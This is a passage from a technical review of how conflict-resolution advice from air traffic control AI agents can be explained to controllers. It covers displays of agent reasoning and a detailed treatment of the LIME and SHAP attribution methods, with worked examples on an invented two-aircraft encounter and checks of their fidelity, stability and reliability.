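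The circles mean different things for the two agents in the study. Hawk follows rules and marks any aircraft that risks losing separation with the selected one, so it would mark A when B is selected. Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together. It begins with the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector and finds the traffic relevant to it. It then adds the traffic relevant to those aircraft, and so on. If a third aircraft, C, limits what A can do, Falcon marks C as well, even if C never comes near B. A controller used to Hawk could easily take the circle around C for a mistake.

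Falcon can draw a complete plan for the selected aircraft and each relevant one. But Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance, so controllers have to judge whether the clearances it has already given form a sensible sequence.

Controllers can use this display to check whether the agent has overlooked an aircraft. If C is about to climb through B's level and has no circle around it, the controller has a specific reason to doubt the advisory. The circles don't show why an aircraft counts as relevant or how strongly it affected the plan. They also give information about the agent only if they come from its own calculations. A separate conflict probe could produce identical circles beside any advisory, but they would show only what the probe had found.

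### Replaying Mallard's decisions

Agent Mallard follows explicit rules, so a display can show its reasoning in more detail. Kent and colleagues describe how it sorts conflicts by whether the aircraft are level, climbing or descending, the angle between their headings, and their relative speed. It would classify A and B as two level aircraft on crossing tracks at similar speeds.

Each kind of conflict has a ranked list of strategies, such as moving to a parallel lane, descending or climbing. Mallard takes the earliest conflict and tries the highest-ranked strategy first. If that causes another conflict, it tries to resolve that one too, making up to three changes in a row before it goes back and tries a different strategy. It accepts the first plan that is safe for every aircraft.

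The proposed history view puts these decisions on a timeline that a controller can drag backwards and forwards. For each conflict, it shows how Mallard classified the conflict, which strategy Mallard selected, and which parts of the aircraft's plans it changed. Another view lists each planned action with the conditions that start and end it. For example, an aircraft might rejoin its route once it is more than 5 NM to the side of the other one. A second pane below the radar picture shows altitude. In the published example, the controller can move the timeline forward about 13 minutes to see one aircraft descend through another's level without enough distance between them.

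Suppose Mallard instructs B to descend and the controller asks why it didn't choose a climb. Mallard may have tried a climb and found that it caused another conflict. It may have ruled out a climb because it had already moved B to a lower level, and its rules don't allow it to reverse a level change until the original conflict has passed. Or the descent may have come first on the list and worked, so Mallard never tested a climb, which might have been just as safe. A history view can distinguish these cases only if it keeps the rejected attempts as well as the final plan.

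Even a complete history would not explain the ranking itself. Mallard's designers, drawing on expert controllers, ranked descending above climbing, and someone who disagrees with that order needs to discuss it with the designers.

Kent and colleagues intend the detailed views for training and later review. During live work, controllers would see the planned trajectories, the points where Mallard is expected to act, the clearances ready to issue, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. They could still look up the reasons for a decision. The team has built prototypes of both versions but has not yet tested how well they work for controllers.

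### Pictures of the traffic and pictures of the reasoning

We can test what a display explains by imagining that a different algorithm had produced the same advisory. Only the parts of the screen that would change can provide information about the algorithm, since the rest describes the traffic or the advisory.

| Display | What another algorithm could change |
|---|---|
| Solution-only display | Nothing |
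| Solution space diagram | Nothing |
| Heat map | Which areas are coloured, and how densely |
| Storyboard | The alternative, if it comes from the algorithm's search |
| Relevant aircraft and plans | The circles and the plans, if the agent supplies them |
| Mallard's history view | The classification, the strategies and the order of attempts |

MAHALO did something close to this swap. Westin and colleagues showed the same kind of solution space diagram beside advisories based on a controller's own habits, on a model of the whole group, and on an optimised model that used no controllers' solutions. The diagram could be correct in all three cases. Borst and colleagues went further and wrote all the advisories in their experiment themselves, while telling participants that a computer had generated them, so there was no algorithm whose reasons the diagram could have shown.

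Nunes and colleagues, who worked on MAHALO, used "domain transparency" to mean highlighting part of the diagram. They used "agent transparency" to mean a text saying why the agent preferred one solution, for example because it strayed less from the route. In the trial, the text described the chosen solution and gave its target distance at the CPA. For the optimised model, this distance was close to a real reason, since target separation was one of the main settings that the learning process adjusted. The group model chose among classes of turn, so the distance given with its advice probably only described the result.

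Since the group model worked from solution space diagrams, the controllers saw much the same information as the network. They still couldn't see which parts of the image had affected its choice.

This matters when a controller tries to predict what the system will do next. Suppose an algorithm has only learned to turn the second aircraft left. In the encounter between A and B, it advises left 10, and the diagram shows left 10 as open and right 10 as closed. The controller could reasonably conclude that the system compared the two. In the mirror image of this encounter, with A coming from the right, the same rule would bring B within 2.4 NM of A. The diagram would then show left 10 as closed, so the controller could reject the advice, but the diagram from the first encounter would have given no warning that the system was likely to make this mistake.

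A designer can avoid the problem by choosing an algorithm that works with the same picture as the controller. Zou and colleagues propose one that finds a path by working out which points on a map an aircraft can reach without entering a conflict zone. Drawing those zones shows why the algorithm ruled out a point. In tests on a simulated Dutch sector, the fastest version found a path in 3.69 milliseconds on average, quick enough to respond as a controller tries out alternatives. Its path was near-optimal in 98.5 percent of cases, compared with 99.7 percent for a slower version that calculates miss distances. The algorithm ignores changes of level and speed and assumes that aircraft turn instantly. The researchers have not yet tested whether controllers understand it better.

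A trained neural network has no list of rejected paths or ranked strategies that a display could show. A designer can show the traffic accurately, but has to estimate the network's reasons by examining how its output depends on its inputs.

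## Computing LIME and SHAP explanations of a conflict advisory

LIME and SHAP don't need access to a model's internal workings, so designers can apply either one to a trained neural network. Each method runs the model on altered versions of a case, records how the output changes, and summarizes the results as one number per input. The methods differ in which altered cases they use and how they turn the outputs into numbers.

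LIME and SHAP are easiest to follow on a function that anyone can check, so the worked examples below treat the miss distance between A and B as the model's output. The examples are invented and don't come from any system or study. Because the miss distance follows from geometry, the results explain the encounter. To explain why a network advised a turn, a designer would have to run the same calculations on the network's output.

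### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Their idea was that a model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole, while a much simpler model can still imitate it near one particular case. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Make many altered versions of the case.
2. Run the original model on each version and record its output.
3. Give each version a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
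4. Choose the few inputs that best account for the outputs.
5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted outputs, using only those inputs.

The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model. The first term measures how badly g imitates f near the case x:

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered case and z′ is the same case in the form the explanation uses, such as a list of which words a text contains. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between z and x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

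The second term, Ω, penalises complicated explanations. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, Ω is infinite if the formula uses more than K inputs, which rules out longer explanations. Finding the best K inputs exactly would take too long, so they select them with Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of the chosen inputs by least squares.

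Their own examples switch words or patches of an image on and off. A heading is a number, so for B's 10-degree left turn the software can vary the turn by a few degrees instead. LIME would normally draw thousands of random variations, but five evenly spaced ones are enough to show the calculation. With σ set to 5 degrees, they give:

| B's left turn | Miss distance | Weight | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
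| 0° | 2.8 NM | 0.02 | 2.9 NM |
| 5° | 5.4 NM | 0.37 | 5.4 NM |
| 10° | 8.0 NM | 1.00 | 8.0 NM |
| 15° | 10.6 NM | 0.37 | 10.6 NM |
| 20° | 13.1 NM | 0.02 | 13.1 NM |

The slope of the line is 0.51, so each further degree of left turn adds about half a nautical mile. A controller could use that to judge how much margin a slightly larger turn would add.

The line fits closely here, but it would mislead anyone who extended it to right turns. For a 10-degree right turn it gives −2.3 NM, but the true miss distance is 2.4 NM. The miss distance falls almost to zero as B turns right, then rises again once B passes ahead of A, and a straight line can't follow that bend. If the designer counted distances as positive when B passes behind A and negative when it passes ahead, the true value would be −2.4 NM and the line would be nearly right. A small change in how the output is defined can therefore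 determine whether LIME's formula works over a wide range or only close to the advisory. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered cases and showing the user the result.

The coefficients also depend on units. If the software also varies B's speed, slowing by one knot adds about 0.05 NM near this clearance. On a bar chart of coefficients, the turn would look ten times as important as the speed, but only because a knot is a small change. Slowing by 40 knots would add about 2.1 NM, compared with 5.1 NM for a 10-degree turn. The designer should multiply each coefficient by a realistic change before comparing them.

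### SHAP

Suppose the system tells B to turn left 10 degrees and slow to 440 knots. This clearance gives a miss distance of 10.1 NM, compared with 2.8 NM if B changes nothing. SHAP splits the 7.3 NM increase between the turn and the slowing, with "no change" as the reference case.

| B's clearance | Miss distance |
|---|---|
| no change | 2.8 NM |
| turn only | 8.0 NM |
| slow only | 5.4 NM |
| turn and slow | 10.1 NM |

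How much each change adds depends on whether the other has already happened. The turn adds 5.2 NM if it comes first, but only 4.7 NM if B has already slowed. SHAP averages over both orders and gives the turn 4.9 NM. The slowing adds 2.6 NM if it comes first and 2.1 NM if it comes second, so it gets 2.4 NM. (The averages use unrounded distances.) The two shares add up to the full 7.3 NM.

The general rule comes from the economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide the winnings of a group among its members. For M inputs, the contribution of input i is

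φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. Here v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, this share is one half for each of the two possible sets S. The second bracket is the change in output when input i is added to S.

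Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the method SHAP and gave the argument for preferring it. They considered explanations that start from a base value and add one number per input, a family that includes LIME's. Within this family, only the Shapley formula meets three requirements. The base value and the numbers must add up to the model's actual output. A missing input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's number must not go down.

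This is a strong result, but it applies only after someone has defined v(S), and the three properties don't define it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this choice is often the most consequential one in the calculation.

A single number per input also hides the overlap between the two changes, which together gain 0.4 NM less than the sum of their separate gains. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, extended SHAP to report such effects separately. In this example, their version would attribute 5.2 NM to the turn and 2.6 NM to the slowing, then subtract 0.4 NM for the overlap. This is more accurate, but ten inputs produce 45 pairs, far too many to show on a radar screen.

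### The reference case and absent inputs

Most models can't run with an input missing, so to calculate v(S), the software has to substitute values for the inputs outside S. The result depends on which values it uses.

Suppose the controller had planned to turn B right 10 degrees at its present speed and wants to know why the system's clearance is better. The natural reference case is then the controller's own plan, which gives a miss distance of 2.4 NM. Changing only the turn to left 10 degrees gives 8.0 NM, changing only the speed gives 0.7 NM, and changing both gives 10.1 NM, as before. The turn now accounts for 7.5 NM of the increase and the slowing for 0.3 NM.

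The advisory and the traffic are unchanged, but the slowing now gets almost no credit because it is harmful after a right turn. B would no longer get ahead of A and would instead pass 0.7 NM behind it. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the first compares the advisory with doing nothing and the second compares it with the controller's own plan. A display that shows either set should name the reference case beside it.

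Developers often use a set of background cases instead of a single reference. The software fills in the absent inputs from each case and averages the outputs. If the background set consisted of "no change" and "right 10", the SHAP values would be 6.2 NM for the turn and 1.3 NM for the slowing, the averages of the two earlier results. A background set of thousands of flights works the same way, but a controller would find it hard to say what the advisory is compared with.

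Filling in inputs one by one can also create traffic situations that could never occur. The agent that Mehmeti and colleagues trained receives both the aircraft's position and its distance to the target. If software replaced only the position, the network would have to respond to a position and a distance that contradict each other. The alternative is to fill in only values that are plausible given the remaining inputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way, but such values are hard to estimate, so in practice they assume that the inputs are independent. The two approaches agree only if the inputs are independent, as Sarpong and Commey point out, but positions, speeds and distances in air traffic rarely are.

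### Sampling and tree-based computation

The Shapley formula requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, and the ten inputs of the reinforcement learning agent described earlier have 1,024, which a computer can still work through. Twenty inputs have about a million, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible for more than 20 inputs.

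One way around this is to draw random orders of the inputs, add the inputs in each order, and average each input's contribution across the orders. Halving the typical error of this estimate takes four times as many orders.

Lundberg and Lee proposed a more efficient method, Kernel SHAP, which is essentially LIME with different weights. It switches inputs on and off, runs the model on each combination, and fits a linear formula. A combination with k of the M inputs present gets the weight

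(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of M. With ten inputs, a combination with one input present gets 70 times the weight of one with five. For the combinations with no inputs and with all of them, the weight is infinite, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at the reference case and at the case being explained.

The four clearances for B show how the weights affect the explanation. Suppose LIME treats the turn and the slowing as on/off switches and weights each clearance by its closeness to the full one, with σ = 1. The weights are then 1 for both changes, 0.37 for either alone and 0.14 for neither. The best fit starts at 3.1 NM and adds 4.8 NM for the turn and 2.3 NM for the slowing. This gives a total of 10.2 NM, compared with a true miss distance of 10.1 NM, and the true starting value is 2.8 NM. Because the effects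 of the two changes overlap, adding a fixed amount for each cannot match all four clearances. LIME puts most of the error on "no change", the clearance furthest from the advisory. Kernel SHAP puts all of it on the two clearances with only one change, and assigns 4.9 NM to the turn and 2.4 NM to the slowing.

In this encounter the disagreement is 0.1 NM, which is too small to matter to a controller. It would be larger if the changes affected each other more strongly.

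The time Kernel SHAP takes depends on how many combinations and background cases the developer uses. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which examines models that predict whether goods travel by air or by truck and ship, used 400 combinations and 25 background cases, so each explanation took 10,000 runs of the model. A small neural network can complete these runs quickly, but Zou and colleagues' path planner, which takes 3.69 milliseconds per path, would need about 37 seconds. The freight study also includes a useful test for programming errors, based on a linear model. Each correct SHAP value for such a model is known in advance, because it equals the input's coefficient times the difference between the input's value and its background average. The study's Kernel SHAP values matched the correct ones to within 0.000005.

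Measured times for computing explanations vary widely. In *ADESSE* (2024), a study of how to explain an agent's advice in tasks such as dispatching taxis, SHAP took more than two minutes for most of the models, while LIME took a few seconds. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 decision trees on a laptop in under three seconds, using 5,000 altered cases, but needed about ten minutes for each prediction of a large image network. Today's computers are faster, but the difference suggests that explanations could still be slow for systems like MAHALO's, whose network also reads images. An explanation that takes two minutes would come too late for a 5-degree left turn by B. The system would have to calculate it before showing the advisory, or keep it for later review.

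Models made of decision trees avoid most of this computation. A decision tree sends a case left or right at each branching point, depending on one input, until the case reaches an output. If that input is absent, the software can follow both branches and weight them by how many training cases went each way. Tree SHAP, the method of Lundberg and colleagues, does this for all combinations of inputs at once. As it moves down the tree, it tracks what share of the combinations of each size would reach each branch.

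For T trees with up to L end points and a depth of D, Tree SHAP's computation grows as T·L·D², instead of T·L·2ᴹ for M inputs. It took 0.08 seconds to explain a model of 1,000 trees with a depth of 10 and 100 inputs. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the growth to T·L·D. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) describes LIME as much faster than SHAP, especially for tree-based models. That may be true of Kernel SHAP, but Tree SHAP's 0.08 seconds makes it doubtful as a general rule. A team that wants SHAP explanations during live work has good reason to consider a tree-based model, if it performs well enough.

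### Choosing which output to explain

Before running LIME or SHAP on a real conflict advisory system, the designer has to pick one number to explain, and such a system usually has several.

The simplest output to explain is a risk score, such as the estimated probability that A and B will lose separation. Attributing this score to the input features can show why the system raised the alarm, but not why it chose a left turn.

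For a network that sorts traffic into classes of turn, like MAHALO's, the designer can explain the score of the advised class. Explaining the difference between two scores is often more useful, such as the score for the advised left turn minus the score for the right turn the controller had in mind. SHAP makes this easy because each input's contribution to the difference is its contribution to the first score minus its contribution to the second.

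Reinforcement learning offers more choices of what to explain. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and the agent's predictions of those outcomes. For conflict advice, the behaviour might be the probability that the agent orders a left turn, and an outcome might be the total reward it then collects. A prediction is the agent's estimate of that reward, usually called the value of an action or situation.

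*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) shows that attributing the value does not explain how an agent behaves or how well it performs, although the value is convenient to use because many agents already calculate it. Suppose heavy traffic lowers the value of turning left, turning right and flying straight on by the same amount. Traffic would get a large negative attribution even though it had no effect on which action the agent chose.

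*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a better output to use for the question "why this turn?" It takes the probability of the chosen action when the agent receives every input, subtracts the probability when it receives none, and divides the difference among the inputs. For agents that don't use probabilities and always take the action with the highest value, the designer could explain the gap between that value and the value of the action the controller preferred. Anything that raises or lowers both values equally then cancels out.

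### Choosing the inputs and handling other aircraft

A network may receive A's position, speed, heading and level as separate numbers, but a controller thinks of A as one aircraft. Five bars for A would be hard to use during live work, so the software should combine them.

In *Enhancing Runway Configuration Assistant Model*, Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues at NASA applied Kernel SHAP to a reinforcement learning system that advises which runways an airport should use. The system had 32 inputs, 24 of which only indicated the hour of the day. They calculated the SHAP values, then combined them into groups such as wind, visibility and six-hour blocks. Wind, cloud ceiling and visibility mattered most, along with the time of day at Denver.

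They averaged the values within each group. If six hourly inputs contribute 0.1 each, the group contributes 0.6, but its average is 0.1. The group values therefore no longer add up to the output, and large groups look less important than they are. Adding the values within each group avoids both problems.

The number of aircraft in a sector also changes from minute to minute, but an ordinary neural network needs a fixed number of inputs. *Comparing attention-based methods with long short-term memory for state encoding* (Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) describes several solutions, and each affects the explanation.

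The network can receive only a fixed number of aircraft, such as the four nearest. Each attribution then belongs to a position in the input list. If C replaces A as the nearest aircraft, the bar for "nearest" now refers to C, so the software has to label each bar with a call sign. An aircraft that isn't on the list gets no bar. The controller should be told this, because the system gave its advice without taking that aircraft into account.

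A recurrent network reads the aircraft one at a time and keeps a running summary. Groot and colleagues found that the order of the aircraft significantly affected how well such a network separated traffic. Its explanations could also depend on the order, so the software computing them would have to keep the remaining aircraft in the same order when it removes one.

Attention, the third solution, gives each aircraft a weight and combines them all at once, so their order doesn't matter. One form of it, additive attention, gave the best safety and the most efficient paths in the simulations. Attention also suits SHAP well because the software can treat each aircraft as one input and leave it out without inventing replacement values. Eight surrounding aircraft have only 256 combinations, few enough for an exact calculation. The result would show how much each aircraft affected the advice, which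 a controller might want to know.

*Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) describes a similar system, which used SHAP in a simulator to mark the aircraft that had most influenced a conflict-resolution agent. The resulting map resembles Project Bluebird's display, which circles relevant aircraft, but Hamm's markings come from the agent's own responses to altered inputs. Hamm also tried the explanations on 26 people from industry and science.

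### Algorithms that return trajectories

ARTIMATION's genetic algorithm returns a set of trajectories. Neither LIME nor SHAP can explain a trajectory directly, so the designer needs a scoring function that turns each solution into a number.

The algorithm already uses a score to rank its candidates. If that score is a sum, the designer can show its parts directly, and SHAP would add nothing to them. For left 10, the display could list the conflict time removed, the distance added and the one order required.

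It is useful when a solution contains several orders and the controller wants to know what each one achieves. The example of B turning and slowing is a small case of this, with the miss distance as the score. If one order contributed almost nothing, the controller could leave it out after checking that the rest of the solution is still safe.

Such an attribution explains why a solution scores well, not why the search found it. To study the search, a developer would have to rerun the whole algorithm many times with slightly changed traffic. Because the algorithm makes random choices, two runs on the same traffic may return different solutions, and the developer would have to separate that variation from the effect of the changed traffic.

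### Uses in aviation

One early use of LIME and SHAP in air traffic management was to explain predictions of whether an incident or accident would occur, rather than conflict advisories. In *Explanation of Machine-Learning Solutions in Air-Traffic Management*, Xie, Pongsakornsathien and colleagues (2021) trained XGBoost, a tree-based model, on Australian weather observations and incident records. The inputs included rainfall, the strongest gust, and the humidity and pressure at 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. They then explained individual predictions with both methods.

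In their comparison, LIME's main weakness was that its results were not stable enough, and SHAP's was slow calculation, though they noted that SHAP can explain tree-based models quickly. None of this would help a controller choose between two turns for B, because the model has no information about individual aircraft.

Xie and colleagues' proposal for showing the explanations is more relevant. The interface would prompt the user only when the predicted risk rose above a safety threshold, but detailed information would be available at any time. This combination of automatic and on-demand explanation would suit conflict advice if the threshold depended on the miss distance. They present the interface as a concept and report no trial with controllers.

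Mehmeti and colleagues came closer to conflict advice with their no-fly zone agent. They discuss LIME and SHAP but used a simpler method, the gradient, to measure how sensitive the agent is to its inputs. A gradient is how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. The agent's network takes six inputs and gives a value for each of three actions: turning 5 degrees left, turning 5 degrees right or keeping the heading. The software scales the gradients of the highest of these values and draws them as a bar chart.

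Computing a gradient takes only one backward pass through the network, so it is much faster than running the model thousands of times. For the miss distance at left 10, the gradient would be 0.51 NM per degree, the same as LIME's result. Unlike SHAP values, gradients use no reference case and don't sum to a meaningful total. Like LIME's coefficients, they depend on the units of each input.

The choice of output matters more here. The bars describe the value of the best action, so they share the weakness of every value-based explanation. Being closer to the target probably raises the value of all three actions, which would produce the long bar for distance late in the flight even if distance did not affect whether the agent turned. The gradient of the difference between the two highest values would have been a better guide to the agent's choice. Mehmeti and colleagues interpreted the charts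 themselves and report no test with controllers.

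## Checking an attribution before a controller sees it

LIME and SHAP return numbers for any model and any case, and the bar chart looks just as tidy when those numbers are misleading. The designer therefore has to check the numbers before a controller sees them. Most published evidence on these checks comes from models of credit, income or house prices. It shows what can go wrong, but not how often that would happen with conflict advice. The worked examples again use the miss distance between A and B as the output, because geometry gives the right answer.

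### Fidelity near the case

The designer should first compare LIME's simple formula with the model it approximates. The usual measure is a weighted R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the formula accounts for. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 means the formula does no better than a constant.

A LIME fit to the miss distance can have a slope of almost exactly 0. The graph of miss distance against B's right turn is a V that reaches zero at about 5.5 degrees and rises by about half a nautical mile per degree on either side. Suppose LIME explains the heading at the bottom of the V by trying turns 10 and 20 degrees to either side, with σ set to 10 degrees. The slopes on the two sides cancel out, leaving a nearly flat line at 2.4 NM with a slope of 0.002 NM per degree. A bar chart would therefore show heading as irrelevant, even though it determines whether the aircraft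 collide.

A narrow fit has the opposite problem. If LIME samples only turns within 2 degrees of the case, it gives −0.52 NM per degree of right turn at 3 degrees right, and +0.52 at 8 degrees right. Both slopes are correct for small changes and have an R² close to 1, but neither shows that the effect reverses in between. Giving the miss distance a sign, as described earlier, turns the V-shaped curve into a roughly straight line. A network's risk score has no such sign and would peak near 5.5 degrees right and fall on both sides, so the designer should plot the output against heading before fitting a line to it.

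An explanation can also be poor when R² is fairly high. If LIME explains a 10-degree left turn by giving equal weight to turns every 10 degrees from 40 left to 20 right, R² is 0.77. But the slope drops from 0.51 to 0.31 NM per degree, and the formula gives 10.7 NM for the 10-degree left turn, where the true value is 8.0 NM. Subtracting the true value from the formula's value at the advised clearance would reveal this error.

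*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) states that there is no standard rule for choosing the width of the fit. *OptiLIME* (2020) showed that a narrower fit follows the model more closely but varies more between runs. On a wine dataset, Gaudel et al. (2022) found in *s-LIME* that a very narrow width reduced every coefficient to zero. The designer should repeat the fit at half and double the chosen width, and treat a change in a coefficient's sign as a failure.

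By default, LIME's standard software for tabular data sorts each input into four bins and reports the effect of being in the same bin as the case. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that two cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If one bin ran from 4 to 12 degrees left, 5 and 10 degrees left would share an explanation, although 5 degrees leaves a margin of 0.4 NM and 10 degrees leaves 3.0 NM. In one of their experiments, changing from four bins to five brought all of LIME's coefficients for a simple linear model close to zero. Turning the binning off is safer for headings and speeds.

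SHAP values always add up to the model's output, so checking the total finds little besides programming errors. *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush* (2023) tested SHAP and LIME on a model of air traffic delays. SHAP reproduced the model's predictions to five decimal places, while LIME was off by 8.62 minutes on average. But SHAP had no similar advantage when the study compared both methods' attributions with those of a model people can read directly.

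A more demanding test changes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures whether the output moves more than it does for low-ranked inputs. The test is useful only if a wrong ranking can fail it. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), the fidelity score for one tree-based model stayed at about 0.62 whether the test covered 3 features or 82, so the score is no evidence that the ranking is right. Scoring above chance is also weak evidence. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports faithfulness correlations of about 0.3 for both methods on wine quality and 0.6 to 0.7 on house prices, where random attributions would score zero.

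### Stability over repeated runs

Both methods usually rely on random samples, so the designer should explain the same advisory several times and compare the results. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses a convenient measure, the average rank correlation over all pairs of runs:

2 / [R(R − 1)] · Σ ρ(a, b)

Here R is the number of runs, and ρ(a, b) is Spearman's correlation between the rankings in runs a and b. A value of 1 means every run put the inputs in the same order. A few runs may be enough. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that the number of runs made little difference for LIME and SHAP, although five runs made the inputs in one dataset look more clearly separated than they were.

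Measuring only how much attribution scores change between runs can miss a change in their order. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on each case, drawing 100 new background cases each time. The runs looked nearly identical by overall distance. But for a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top-ranked input differed in 43 percent of the pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the input that usually ranked first did so about 96 percent of the time. Explanations could be unstable even when the model was highly confident in its prediction.

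Suppose the software circles the aircraft with the largest SHAP value on a radar display, and aircraft A and C have almost equal values. If it recalculates every 30 seconds, as often as the TAPAS system chose its actions, the circle could jump between A and C because of random sampling alone. A controller could mistake this for a change in the traffic. Fixing the random seed would stop the jumping but hide the uncertainty. It would be better to circle both aircraft whenever repeated runs don't consistently rank one above the other.

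The designer should run this check on busy traffic as well as on pairs of aircraft. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), a study of business process records, found that LIME became less stable as the records got longer, especially with a neural network, and that SHAP was more consistent. A crowded sector also gives a model more input, so LIME may have the same problem there.

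Tree SHAP passes this check automatically because it uses no random sampling. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), ten runs gave identical values. But when two different models made the same prediction, their explanations had at least one different input in the top three 76.8 percent of the time. The designer should also retrain the model and compare explanations for advisories that both versions give. Otherwise, a software update may change the reasons controllers see for the same left turn.

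### Sensitivity to the reference case

For SHAP, the designer should calculate the values against each reference case a controller might plausibly have in mind. An attribution fails this check if an input's SHAP value changes sign or rank between reference cases and the display doesn't show which one was used.

The earlier example explained an advisory for B to turn left 10 degrees and slow to 440 knots, with "no change" as the reference. Suppose the controller had instead planned to turn B right 15 degrees at 480 knots. The table shows the miss distances for both references, and for a right turn of 10.5 degrees, in nautical miles:

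| Reference | Reference alone | Heading only | Speed only | Both | Heading's contribution | Speed's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.8 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 10.1 | +4.9 | +2.4 |
| Right 10.5° | 2.6 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 10.1 | +7.5 | 0.0 |
| Right 15° | 4.95 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 10.1 | +5.8 | −0.6 |

Slowing down raises the advisory's miss distance from 8.0 to 10.1 NM, but with right 15 as the baseline, SHAP gives speed a contribution of −0.6 NM. A controller could easily conclude that the advisory would be better without the slowing. The contribution is negative because SHAP averages the effects of slowing in two clearances. After the left turn, slowing adds 2.1 NM. In right 15 at 440 knots, a clearance that nobody proposed, B slows down while trying to pass ahead of A and loses 3.4 NM. With right 10.5 as the baseline, the two effects cancel out and speed appears not to matter.

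Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers SHAP and any other method whose values add up to the change in output and which treats each input on its own when the inputs act separately. With such a method, a zero does not show that the model ignores an input, and a positive value does not show that increasing the input would raise the output. For models as flexible as neural networks, the attributions alone can't guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing. This is a worst-case result, and a particular network may behave better, but the designer can't tell from the attributions whether it does.

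A large background set doesn't solve the problem either, because it only averages the values for its individual cases, as *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves. A set made up of "no change" and "right 15" would give speed a value of +0.9 NM and hide the change of sign between the two cases. Comparing several ordinary background sets may not reveal that change. In *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), random, clustered and complete sets of training data gave very similar explanations of a house price, while a deliberately chosen reference gave a quite different one.

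### Correlated inputs and impossible traffic

Altering inputs one at a time can create the impossible traffic described earlier. For example, the position inputs may put A and B 59.5 NM apart while the distance input, taken from a background case, is 12 NM. The training data contained no such contradictions, so the network's output may be meaningless, but SHAP still includes it in the average.

The designer can check the altered cases for inconsistencies by recalculating every distance, bearing and predicted miss distance from the altered positions and velocities, then counting the cases where the results don't match the values in the case. If there are many, the designer should remove them and see whether the explanation changes. LIME needs the same check because, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, it samples each input independently by default.

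Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, show how much contradictory inputs can change an attribution. In their example, a model rejects a loan application from a 35-year-old, using inputs that include both age and a "life stage" determined by age. Kernel SHAP ranked life stage first, partly because it had evaluated impossible combinations, such as a 35-year-old in the "older" group. When the researchers allowed only valid combinations, life stage received a value of zero and age ranked first. They calculated both sets of values exactly, so sampling error did not cause the difference.

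For air traffic, the simplest fix is to change the traffic itself rather than the table of inputs. The software can move an aircraft in a simulator and recalculate everything that depends on its position. The agent that Mehmeti and colleagues trained would need this because its target never moves, so the aircraft's position determines its distance to the target.

After the repair, the explanation can't show whether a network uses distance or position if the two always change together, even if the network responds strongly to distance and hardly at all to position. An engineer looking for a faulty input may therefore also want the version that includes impossible cases. An input can also score low only because another input carries the same information. Salih and colleagues describe a test for this, which repeatedly removes the top-ranked input, retrains the model, and measures how much the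 order of the others changes. On data about airline passengers' satisfaction, the test's scores for four models ranged from 0.23 for the most stable to 0.45 for the least stable.

### Agreement between methods

Finally, the designer can run LIME and SHAP on the same advisory and compare the results. The simplest measure is the share of the top k inputs that the two methods have in common. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) adds stricter measures that also compare the order of the inputs, their signs, or both. For conflict advice, the signs deserve the most attention, because a wrong sign can make a helpful instruction look harmful.

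Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but the input LIME ranked first was only eleventh under SHAP. A designer who checked only the shared inputs would have missed that difference.

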